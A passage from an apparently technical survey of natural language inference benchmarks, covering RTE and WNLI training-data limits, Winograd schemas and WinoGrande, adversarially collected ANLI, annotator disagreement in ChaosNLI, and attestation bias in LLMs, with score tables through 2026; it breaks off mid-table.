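Results vary more on other tests. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most models with overall scores above 90% also handled negation well in defeasible arguments. GPT-4o was an exception and scored at or below chance on three patterns when it had no worked examples.

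Negation can also have more than one reading. If a timetable lists no Sunday train, a reader may conclude that there is none, or only that the timetable does not settle the matter. Lawyers and programmers often specify in advance which reading applies. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of rules and told them which of four precise readings of negation to follow. Two frontier models got every item in the main test right. The strongest open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the reading, and all the open models changed their answers on more than half of the items when the same rules appeared in a different order.

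## Small training sets and pronouns in RTE and WNLI

SNLI and MNLI are large enough for a model to learn both the task and the annotators' habits, but RTE has only about 2,500 training pairs and WNLI has 634. No network can learn much English from so few examples, so a good score on either dataset depends mostly on what the model learned in pretraining or from another labelled dataset.

### Pooling the RTE competitions

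RTE comes from yearly competitions that began in 2005. For GLUE, Wang and colleagues pooled the data from the first, second, third and fifth. The fourth competition's data was not public, and the sixth and seventh did not fit the usual two-sentence task. The pooled dataset has more test pairs (3,000) than training pairs.

RTE's hypotheses seem to contain few cues to their labels. A classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on the hypotheses alone scored 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. The same method scored 54.3% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33%. Part of the difference may be that RTE's 2,500 hypotheses are too few for a word-counting classifier to learn from.

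Early scores were low. Wang and colleagues' 2018 baselines scored between 50% and 59% on the test set, where guessing gives about 50%.

### Training on MNLI first

Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, took a pretrained model, trained it on a large labelled dataset such as MNLI, replaced its final classifier, and then fine-tuned it on the small target dataset. The MNLI classifier doesn't fit RTE, which has two labels instead of three, so only the changes to the network beneath it carry over. The table shows accuracy on RTE's test set.

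| Pretrained model | RTE only | MNLI, then RTE |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, a network from before BERT | 52.3% | 54.4% |
| OpenAI GPT | 56.0% | 69.1% |
| BERT, large version | 70.1% | 80.1% |

The gain from training on another dataset before RTE depends on the dataset. BERT scored 70.0% on RTE's development set without this step, 83.4% after training on MNLI and 80.1% after SNLI. Training it first to spot duplicate questions gave 74.7%. Training it first to spot sentences with swapped words gave 59.6%, which is worse than no extra training.

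Phang and colleagues also cut the RTE training set by more than half, to 1,000 pairs. BERT then scored 69.0% on its own and 82.7% when trained on MNLI first. The smaller training set lowered both scores by about a point, while the MNLI training raised the score by more than 13 points.

These development scores are rough, because each is the best of 20 runs on the same items. In another experiment the researchers capped every training set at 5,000 examples. RTE has fewer than that, so the cap should not affect it, yet BERT without MNLI scored 74.0% instead of 70.0%. The 10-point gain on the 3,000 test pairs is more reliable.

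That gain is also evidence that BERT learned more from MNLI than its annotators' writing habits, which should help little on RTE. But BERT may still have relied on word overlap, a shortcut that could carry over from MNLI to RTE.

Better pretraining can bring much of the same improvement. In the RoBERTa paper, Liu and colleagues report that the large version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on RTE alone, reached a median of 86.6% on the development set, against 70.4% for BERT. They still found it helpful to start from a model trained on MNLI for their leaderboard entry, which combined several models and scored 88.2% on the test set.

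### RTE scores in 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the smaller version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned separately on each dataset, and eight LLMs without task-specific training. The table gives accuracy on intact development items.

| System | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 88.8% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.5% | 74.2% |
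| OLMo 3 7B | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.6% | 80.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 80.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 70.8% | 87.8% |

RoBERTa beats five of the eight LLMs on MNLI but loses to all of them on RTE. The amount of training explains much of this reversal. Three passes through the data in batches of 32 give about 37,000 updates on MNLI but only about 230 on RTE. A newer encoder design did not help, since ModernBERT scored 58.7% on RTE, below the original BERT's 64.0%. The LLMs gain little from RTE examples, and putting five in the prompt changed the two OLMo 3 models' scores by less than a point.

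The RTE development set has only 277 items, so one item changes the score by 0.36 points, and the margin of error is three to five points either way. Qwen's lead over DeepSeek is eight items, which is too few to rank them. The gap between the LLMs and RoBERTa is much larger.

Fine-tuning on so little data can also fail outright. An earlier published score for a RoBERTa model trained on RTE sentences without their nouns was 47.3%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that this was exactly the share of entailed items in the development set, so the model had probably given the same answer every time. Their own three runs averaged 62.9%. When the training data is intact and nouns are removed from the test items, RTE accuracy still falls much closer to chance than MNLI accuracy does.

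### From a pronoun to an inference pair

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped create the challenge, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The name refers to an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence."

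A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", most readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", most take it to mean the demonstrators. Grammar allows either noun in both sentences, so readers presumably rely on knowing why a council would refuse a permit.

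Levesque ruled out schemas that a simpler clue could solve. He excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because pills cannot be pregnant. He also excluded a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Pairing the sentences also guards against simple clues. Any clue that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences, such as choosing the nearest noun, picks the same noun in both and is right in exactly one.

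A full schema gives four inference items, because either noun can replace the pronoun in either sentence.

| Verb in the premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| feared | The city councilmen feared violence. | Entailment |
| feared | The demonstrators feared violence. | Not entailment |
| advocated | The city councilmen advocated violence. | Not entailment |
| advocated | The demonstrators advocated violence. | Entailment |

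All four hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premises. A model that predicts "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis would be right on two of the four.

### At chance, or below it

Winograd schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, wrote about three an hour, and the standard collection stopped at 285 sentences. This is why WNLI has so few training pairs. Its 146 test pairs come from new examples based on fiction books.

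WNLI's training pairs are split evenly between the two labels, so a model can't learn from them that "not entailment" is the correct label for 65% of the test pairs. A model can therefore learn something about pronouns and still score below a program that always answers "not entailment".

Wang and colleagues found that some hypotheses in the development set also appear in the training set with the opposite label, because the premises differ. For example, "The potatoes are on top of the flour, so they have to be moved first" (adapted from one of Davis's schemas) entails "The potatoes have to be moved first", but if "on top of" is changed to "underneath", the new premise does not. A model that memorises the label of each training hypothesis will get those development items wrong. If every development item had such a counterpart in the training set, perfect memorisation would score 0%.

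None of Wang and colleagues' baselines beat the constant answer, so they entered the constant answer's score, 65.1%, for every baseline. Phang and colleagues did the same for BERT, following the practice of BERT's developers. Nangia and Bowman report that Devlin and colleagues avoided what they called "the problematic WNLI set", and that several other papers excused poor results by suggesting that the task was broken. The repeated 65.1% scores in the early GLUE results therefore don't measure the models' performance.

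Nangia and Bowman disagreed that the task was broken and saw the result as a weakness of neural networks when training data is scarce and simple cues are missing. People score about 96% on WNLI, one of the highest human scores in GLUE, which suggests the labels are sound. Still, leaving WNLI out became the norm. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) describes this as standard practice, and *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) evaluates on RTE and MNLI but not WNLI.

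### Turning the pairs back into pronouns

The first model to beat the constant answer treated WNLI as a fill-in-the-blank task rather than as inference. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) used the hypothesis to find the pronoun in the premise, hid the pronoun, and had BERT predict which noun best fills the gap, as it does with hidden words in pretraining. The answer is "entailment" if BERT gives the noun in the hypothesis a higher probability than every other noun in the sentence.

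They also added pronoun data. One source was a set of about 1,300 easier pronoun problems. The other was 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences in which a noun occurs twice and the program hides its second occurrence. For a sentence $s$ with the correct noun $c_1$ and a wrong noun $c_2$, the training loss is

$$L = -\log P(c_1 \mid s) + \alpha \max\bigl(0,\ \log P(c_2 \mid s) - \log P(c_1 \mid s) + \beta\bigr)$$

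with $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The first term raises the probability of the correct noun. The second penalises the model unless the correct noun leads by a margin of $\beta$. Suppose the log-probabilities are −3.0 for the correct noun and −2.9 for the wrong one. The second term is then $20 \times (0.1 + 0.2) = 6$. If they are −2.5 and −3.0, the correct noun leads by 0.5 and the second term is zero.

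| System | Extra pronoun data | WNLI test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "not entailment" | – | 65.1% |
| BERT, hidden pronoun, no fine-tuning | None | 65.8% |
| BERT, hidden pronoun | 1,300 pronoun problems | 71.9% |
| BERT, hidden pronoun | Pronoun problems and Wikipedia | 74.7% |
| RoBERTa, hidden pronoun, several models combined | None | 89.0% |
| People | – | about 96% |

At its best, BERT gets 14 more of the 146 test items right than always giving the same answer would, and the Wikipedia sentences account for only about four of those 14.

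RoBERTa used the same kind of ranking but no outside pronoun data. It was fine-tuned only on the WNLI examples with a correct noun, which excluded more than half of the training set. It reached 89.0% after fine-tuning on around 300 examples, whereas BERT had reached 74.7% with millions. WNLI's training set was therefore neither too small nor too flawed to be of use.

RoBERTa's score of 91.3% on the development set is less trustworthy than its test score. When the task is to choose a noun, two pairs that share a premise become the same question with the same answer. Because the training and development sets share premises, memorising the training set now raises the development score instead of lowering it. The test schemas came from a separate, unpublished collection.

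### Better inference or a better format

To separate the two, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, gave the same models the same sentences in six formats. At one extreme, the model decides, yes or no, whether the pronoun refers to one marked noun. At the other, it ranks all the candidate nouns as replacements for the hidden pronoun. The researchers ran each format 60 times with different settings and random seeds.

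Moving from the first format to the last raised validation accuracy by 21.1% for RoBERTa and 10.5% for BERT. Many runs in the other formats ended near chance, while the ranking format was more stable, with a standard deviation of two points for RoBERTa. On the test set, where the researchers combined the five best runs of each format, the gap shrank to about nine items (86% against 80%). The format therefore seems to affect how reliably fine-tuning works more than how accurate the best runs are.

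Ranking is easier because the model only has to find the best candidate, not judge whether one candidate is good enough. Comparing two versions of a sentence also cancels out the words they share, leaving the difference between the nouns. Neither advantage gives the model more knowledge about councils or permits.

RoBERTa still beat BERT when both used the ranking format, which suggests that pretraining improved. But the rise from 65% to 89% within about a year came partly from a change in how researchers framed the task. A model that ranks nouns also does not determine whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, so a high score in this format is direct evidence of pronoun resolution but only indirect evidence of inference.

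Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues also tested directly whether BERT answers consistently. In about half of the original schemas, the two nouns can be swapped, and the correct answer should change with them. Their best BERT was right on 73% of these sentences before the swap and 71% after it, but changed its answer correctly only 55% of the time. Training on paired sentences seemed to help. When trained on half of the 1,300 pronoun problems, BERT scored 70.3% on the original schemas if the examples came in pairs and 66.3% if it received only one sentence from each pair.

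### WinoGrande and the end of the challenge

At the only public Winograd competition, held in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 pronoun questions that were meant to be about as hard as Winograd schemas but did not come in pairs. By the end of 2019, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on a new dataset called WinoGrande had scored 90.1% on 273 of the original Winograd sentences. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) reports that the same model scored 85.6% on WNLI and 79.1% on WinoGrande itself, where people score 94%.

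WinoGrande was designed as a test that models could not pass without common sense. Crowdworkers wrote about 44,000 sentences, each prompted by a random how-to article, and other workers checked them. A filter then removed items that were too easy. It turned each item into a RoBERTa vector, then repeatedly trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and discarded items that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. This left 12,282 items.

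WinoGrande's filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining items had no twin, so a clue unrelated to the changed word is no longer guaranteed to be right only half the time. They also found items that break Levesque's rules. In one, a man is diagnosed with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the reader must decide which had terrible nerves. Word association is enough to answer it. In another, the reader is told that some tablecloths are square and must then decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. By 2021, a fine-tuned T5 had scored 91.3% on WinoGrande.

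Kocijan, Davis and colleagues conclude that the challenge was a poor test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would need it too. They cite Elazar and colleagues (2021), who blamed the high scores on lenient evaluation, remaining cues and leakage from training data. Correcting for these problems lowered the scores considerably. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for it. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) also says that systems could exploit weaknesses in the test without human-level intelligence.

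Their argument about the test still holds, since a method that works only for one narrow task can score well on a benchmark made of that task. Their claim that language models lack common sense is less convincing now. Elazar and colleagues studied only models with supervised training, and the failures that Kocijan, Davis and colleagues mention come from systems from 2022 or earlier.

When they designed the challenge, they considered requiring an explanation with each answer, but dropped the idea because nobody had a clear way to grade explanations. They now suggest testing common sense with longer tasks, such as answering open questions about a whole document, and accept that these will be harder to score.

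## Adversarially collected examples and disagreement between annotators

The filter behind WinoGrande removed finished items that were too easy for a model. In adversarial collection, people test examples against a model as they write them, and keep trying until it gives a wrong answer. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build ANLI, the dataset on which models lose far more accuracy than on MNLI when words are removed.

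### Writing hypotheses that fool a model

Collection took place in three rounds, each with four steps.

1. A crowdworker, the writer, received a passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. The current model labelled the pair, and the writer saw the probability of each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.
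3. If the model was wrong, the writer suggested why, and two other people checked the label. A third person settled any split. The researchers discarded pairs on which the writer and the checkers still disagreed.
4. The researchers trained a new model on the collected pairs and older data, then began the next round with new passages.

In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The writer's target label was entailment, and their hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model predicted "neutral", but both checkers agreed with the writer.

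| Round | Model to fool | Passages | Training / development / test pairs | Pairs that fooled the model, confirmed | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, trained also on FEVER (a fact-checking dataset) and round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, trained also on round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to articles, RTE | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

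The training sets also include pairs that the model labelled correctly, which nobody checked. The test sets contain only confirmed model errors, with equal numbers of each label, so random guessing scores 33%. The next table gives accuracy for models trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds. XLNet was another pretrained network of the time.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI, matched |
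|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 60.2% |

On rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, RoBERTa's accuracy was less than three points higher when it was given the premise as well as the hypothesis. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult the test sets are. But the hypothesis-only scores are about 10 to 16 points above guessing, so ANLI's hypotheses contain cues to the label, and RoBERTa's scores on the later rounds may depend mostly on them.

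Training on ANLI did not lower scores on SNLI or MNLI, and it improved scores on some of the stress tests. RoBERTa's accuracy on number comparisons rose from 62% to 81%, and on antonyms from about 79% to 84%. The paper also lists negation and word overlap among the tests that benefited, but RoBERTa's scores on those two changed by less than a point.

### Whether selection skews the test

A test made of one model's errors is biased against that model. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 items right and share 40 of their errors. On a test of only the 100 items that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%, though they are equally accurate on the full set.

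ANLI shows this effect. After training on the first two rounds but not the third, the RoBERTa models that writers had to fool in round 3 scored 20.4% on that round's test set. BERT scored 33.4% after the same two rounds, although it was almost five points worse than RoBERTa on MNLI. Training on round 3 put RoBERTa ahead by only about one point, compared with 16 points on round 1, where writers had tried to fool BERT. Because the examples in each round were written to fool one of the two models, none of these ANLI gaps is a fair measure of how much better RoBERTa is.

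Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used a filter like WinoGrande's to remove easy items from the development sets of MNLI, SNLI and two commonsense tests. They ran the filter with each of 18 encoders in turn, then scored all 18 on the items that were left. Stronger filtering models left harder items. When the strongest model did the filtering, no encoder scored above 45% on the remaining MNLI items, though most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set.

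The ranking of the encoders changed with the choice of filtering model, and an encoder did much worse when it shared its pretrained weights with the filter. Some changes in ranking are inevitable when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, because a few items can change a model's rank. The filter also kept a disproportionate share of items on which annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most debatable labels. Phang, Chen and colleagues saw similar signs in ANLI but thought there were too few adversarially written datasets for a firm conclusion, and they did not reject the method.

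Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that adversarial test sets guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that a benchmark should measure.

In rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, the software picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The models were all of one type, though, and Nie and colleagues suggest using more varied ones. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for adversarial data collection, accepts that purely adversarial collection can produce unnatural data. It recommends testing on ordinary examples as well, to measure both average and worst-case performance. It also defends the method, arguing that over enough rounds, writers will find and correct any bias in the model.

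*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) tested repeated rounds of adversarial collection by comparing three groups of writers. One group faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another faced a model that never changed, and a third worked without a model. Phang, Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that many rounds produce better training data, whereas earlier studies with less data of this kind had found gains on adversarial tests and losses elsewhere. This supports adversarial collection for training, but is weaker evidence on whether the resulting test sets are fair.

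The unfairness matters less for newer models, because ANLI's writers targeted encoders from 2018 and 2019 and so did not single out any one of the LLMs that researchers now compare on it. Debatable labels still affect every model. An expert flagged only 3–4% of ANLI's development items as ambiguous or doubtful, but this was one person's judgement.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

ANLI's third round was the hardest of the five datasets on which Madaan and colleagues tested six pretrained-only models in November 2024. The others were SNLI, MNLI, HANS and αNLI, in which a model chooses which of two events better explains how a short story ends. The largest models, including Llama 3.1 405B, did far better on ANLI than a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%, even with examples in the prompt.

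Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report accuracy on all three rounds for models available in 2026. The LLMs were given no examples, while the RoBERTa in the table is the fully trained model that Nie and colleagues released.

| System | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |
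| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 56.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% |

Grok's score comes from only the first 400 items per task, so its lead of less than three points over Qwen is weak evidence that reasoning helps. Muse Glimmer's score is probably too low, because the model gave one label to 56% of round 1 items, though each label is correct for only a third of them. The averages don't show whether any model has passed 70% on round 3, which is harder than the other two. After correction for its preferred answers, OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0%, 61.1% and 56.8% on the three rounds. The people who wrote the items never saw OLMo, so the later rounds seem to be harder in general and not just for RoBERTa.

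A September 2026 study helps explain what makes ANLI hard. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues trained a small language model to label pairs without giving it any of the original text. One program splits each sentence into simple statements, and another turns these into triples such as "girl, AtLocation, park", using a fixed list of 28 relations. The system then adds related facts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. They wanted a person to be able to trace every decision to a short list of facts.

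| Test set | Text | Graphs | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 89.7% | 97% |
| ANLI round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | 63% |
| ANLI round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | 54% |
| ANLI round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 59% |

The graphs keep who did what and where, which is nearly enough for SNLI's photo captions. They lose the difference between "in 1953" and "since 1953", along with most comparisons and many modifiers in long passages. ANLI's writers often relied on such details. Numbers, including dates and ages, were involved in 38% of the round 1 development items that an expert sorted by type. About 600,000 extra training pairs raised the graph model's ANLI accuracy by only 0.6 points on average, so more data is unlikely to close the gap. Some of the loss comes from mistakes in building the graphs, since the program that splits sentences got stuck repeating itself on 7% of ANLI's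 sentences.

### A hundred labels for each pair

Giving each pair in a dataset one correct label assumes that people would agree on it. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, tested this assumption by collecting 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed on a label. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers αNLI.

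Carelessness can look like disagreement, so the researchers included some pairs whose label more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed on, and blocked workers who got too many of them wrong. The remaining workers labeled about 92% of these pairs correctly. The examples below are shortened.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Original label | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | She is listening to music | Entailment | 93 neutral, 7 entailment |
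| A person glides through the air under a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | Entailment | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of pistols | He saw Adrin preparing to fire | Neutral | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

In the headphones and pistols examples, the original label was probably a mistake or depended on who happened to annotate the pair. In the parachute example, people really do disagree. The new majority differed from the original label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. The MNLI changes amount to about 508 pairs, or 5% of the whole development set. A system that always gave the most popular answer would therefore score about 95% on MNLI's original labels. The best systems already score about 92%, which leaves little room to measure further progress on the benchmark.

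Encoders from 2019 and 2020 were right about 90% of the time on the pairs annotators agreed on most and about 50% of the time on those they agreed on least. But ambiguity does not explain all the models' errors. Nie, Zhou and Bansal had a separate group of people label 200 pairs from each dataset, again with 100 labels per pair, and compared that group's majority answers with the original labels and with the majority answers from the first 100 labels.

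| | MNLI, original label | MNLI, new majority | SNLI, original label | SNLI, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 67.4% | 63.5% | 74.9% | 78.7% |
| Separate group of people | 66% | 86% | 77.5% | 94% |

RoBERTa did about as well as people when scored against the original labels, but it was 22 points behind them on MNLI and 15 behind on SNLI when scored against the more reliable labels. The contested items therefore still show a gap between people and models, but only if enough people label them.

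Llama 3.1 405B, the best model in Madaan and colleagues' study, shows the same two effects. In one of the 40 ambiguous MNLI errors they examined, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis says that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign best. The official label is neutral, presumably because there could be other campaigns. The model answered "entailment", as did 66 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators. Replacing the official labels with majority labels raised the model's accuracy on ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs from 64.0% to 69.7%, still well below the 86% that people reached. Forty errors is a small sample, and the paper's printed examples come from ChaosNLI, whose MNLI pairs were already contested.

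### Comparing two sets of opinions

If people divide 66 to 32 to 2, a single label loses information. A fuller test compares a model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the labels,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k + q_k}{2}$$

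Each sum measures how far one distribution is from $m$, the average of the two. ChaosNLI reports the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. With natural logarithms, this distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions with no label in common.

For the pair about Liddy's campaign, the shares of annotators choosing entailment, neutral and contradiction are $p = (0.66, 0.32, 0.02)$. Suppose a model gives $q = (0.95, 0.04, 0.01)$. The average of the two is $m = (0.805, 0.18, 0.015)$. The sum for the annotators is 0.059 and the sum for the model is 0.093, so the divergence is 0.076 and the distance is 0.28. The next table compares this answer with two other invented ones.

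| Answer | Probabilities | Distance from the 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.62, 0.35, 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Confident model | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |

The confident model picks the most popular label, but its probabilities are barely closer to the annotators' choices than an even spread would be. This is because it gives almost no probability to neutral, which 32 annotators chose. The real results are similar, and worse on MNLI.

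| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate group of people | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| RoBERTa | 0.221 | 0.311 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.383 | 0.302 |

None of the encoders matched the distribution of people's labels on MNLI better than giving every label equal probability did, and the larger versions did slightly worse than the smaller ones. By 2024, all six models tested by Madaan and colleagues were closer to people than this baseline, and the larger ones were closer than the smaller ones. The distance shrank steadily during pretraining but was still much larger than the distance between two groups of people.

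### Reasoning models and human disagreement

A model that writes out its steps could consider both readings of an ambiguous pair, so its final probabilities might better reflect how people divide. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the answer probabilities of seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI before and after reasoning. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the division among people in nearly every case. It also raised accuracy on SNLI for all seven models, by 1 to 21 points, but lowered accuracy on MNLI for five.

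Chen, Hu and colleagues had each model answer using the reasoning written by every other model, to separate the effect of the reasoning text from that of the model. On MNLI, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy. The answering model accounted for 83% of the variation in divergence, and the text for 9%.

They conclude that reasoning determines the top answer but has little effect on the probabilities of the others. The reasoning text explained 38% of the variation when they kept the first 80% of it, 65% when they kept 90%, and 99% when they kept all of it. The full text usually ends by stating an answer, so much of the effect on accuracy could come from models repeating that answer.

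Their finding about probabilities depends partly on the method of calculation. Instead of using the softmax, they divided each label's raw score by the sum of the three. Scores of 20, 15 and 12 then become 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, where the softmax would give the top label 0.99. This keeps every model close to equal probabilities, so their figures are not comparable with ChaosNLI's. It can also make differences between models look like differences in opinion, because adding the same amount to all three scores changes the probabilities. Two checks still support their conclusion. A softened softmax gave a similar split, 77% to 13%, and so did a measure that uses only the order of the labels, at 71% to 13%.

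Disagreement about an inference can also be a matter of degree. If there was an accident on the highway, traffic was probably worse than usual, but none of the three labels means "probably". For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) had 25 to 30 people rate each of 210 such inferences from 0 to 100. Ratings for a single item clustered around one value, whereas the labels for ChaosNLI's parachute pair were split. When new groups of people rerated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated with the original averages at 0.97 or higher, so the average judgements are stable even where individuals differ.

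Eight reasoning models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each inference 30 times. Their ratings matched people's on very likely and very unlikely inferences, but the models rarely gave ratings near the middle. Their answers also varied less than people's on nearly every item. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, produced nonsense before it produced human-like variation. The researchers tried increasing reasoning effort on 30 items, and no model's median rating changed by a statistically reliable amount. They also read 100 reasoning texts, and in 90 of them the model did consider alternative outcomes, such as taking a bike with a flat tyre to a shop instead of pumping the tyre up.

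The lack of variation is the weaker part of this evidence, because thirty answers from one model are more like one person answering thirty times than like thirty people, and one person would also vary less than a crowd. Combining the answers of all eight models brought the ratings closer to people's, though not as close as a second group of people came. The missing middle ratings are stronger evidence, because a model could match the typical human judgement by giving a rating of 50 every time.

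## Remembered facts and word frequency in place of the premise

An LLM can label a premise-hypothesis pair without weighing the premise, by recalling from its pretraining text whether the hypothesis is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) call this tendency attestation bias in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. A hypothesis-only classifier also ignores the premise, but it relies on the writing habits of one dataset's annotators, whereas a remembered fact can influence the answer on any dataset.

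They also describe a relative frequency bias, in which a model accepts a hypothesis more readily if its predicate is more common than the premise's. A predicate here is the part of a sentence that relates the names in it, such as "defeated" in "Arsenal defeated Chelsea". Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and sprinting entails running. Comparing frequencies therefore often gives the right answer without any grasp of meaning.

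### Entailments that hold in one direction

McKenna and colleagues used the Levy/Holt dataset, in which the two sentences in each pair contain the same two names and differ only in their predicates. They kept the directional pairs, where one predicate entails the other but not the reverse. For example, if Arsenal defeated Chelsea, then Arsenal played Chelsea, but playing does not entail defeating. Half of the 1,784 test pairs are entailments, and a model cannot identify them only by detecting that two predicates are related.

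They tested LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B, with four worked examples in the prompt. They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown, and counted it as attested for that model if the model called it true.

They then altered the pairs in several ways. The table carries one pair through all of them.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
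|---|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | India exports rice | Entailment |
| Random premise | India taxes rice | India exports rice | Not entailment |
| Generic arguments | Location X exports tons of food Y | Location X exports food Y | Entailment |
| Random arguments, rare names | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies | Entailment |
| Random arguments, common names | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | Helsinki exports Granny Smith | Entailment |

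The random-premise row is an invented illustration. In McKenna and colleagues' own example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis stays "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The new premise does not support the hypothesis, but the hypothesis is just as well known.

With random premises, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses that it had labeled true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. The researchers counted about 10% of the random premises as entailing the hypothesis, which is too few to explain GPT-3.5's 41.3%. LLaMA and PaLM were only pretrained, so the bias does not depend on training to follow instructions.

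The other versions change the names but keep the correct label. A model that bases its answer on the predicates should answer as before, but all three models classified fewer of the entailed pairs as entailment.

| Share of entailed pairs accepted | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
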